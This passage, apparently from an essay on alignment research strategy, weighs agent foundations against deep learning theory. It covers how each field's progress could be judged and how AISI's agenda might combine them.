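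### What follows for agent foundations

The sceptical argument does not show that agent foundations is the better choice, because judging which field is more tractable requires evidence about both, and deep learning theory's poor record is evidence about only one. NickGabs criticises agent foundations, arguing that it has helped to frame the alignment problem but has largely failed to make progress on solving it, and that MIRI, the organization most associated with it, has partly abandoned it. *Theory* lists only ten papers under agent foundations, which shows that the field is small but not whether its ideas are right.

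Agent foundations also needs a different kind of evidence, because a theorem about ideal agents does not forecast a training curve, and experiments on networks can seldom refute it. One could ask instead whether its theorists identified problems before engineers ran into them, and whether its theorems still apply to agents with limited computation. Its defenders claim some success on the first, since many machine-learning researchers now study problems that theorists of idealized agents had described years earlier. Those descriptions would be qualitative predictions, and someone would have to check each one as strictly as the predictions of deep learning theory.

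The two fields may not be rivals. *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* argues that people who inspect a network's internals need to know which problems to look for, and that agent foundations is important for knowing this. AISI's learning-theory agenda puts agent foundations and inner alignment under the same heading, although NickGabs thinks agent foundations helps little with inner alignment. AISI asks for a theory of agents that must learn how the world works while acting in it with limited computation, and for guarantees that hold even when the agent can modify itself. Researchers would need the mathematics of agents to state such a guarantee, and a theory of training to show that a real network satisfies it.
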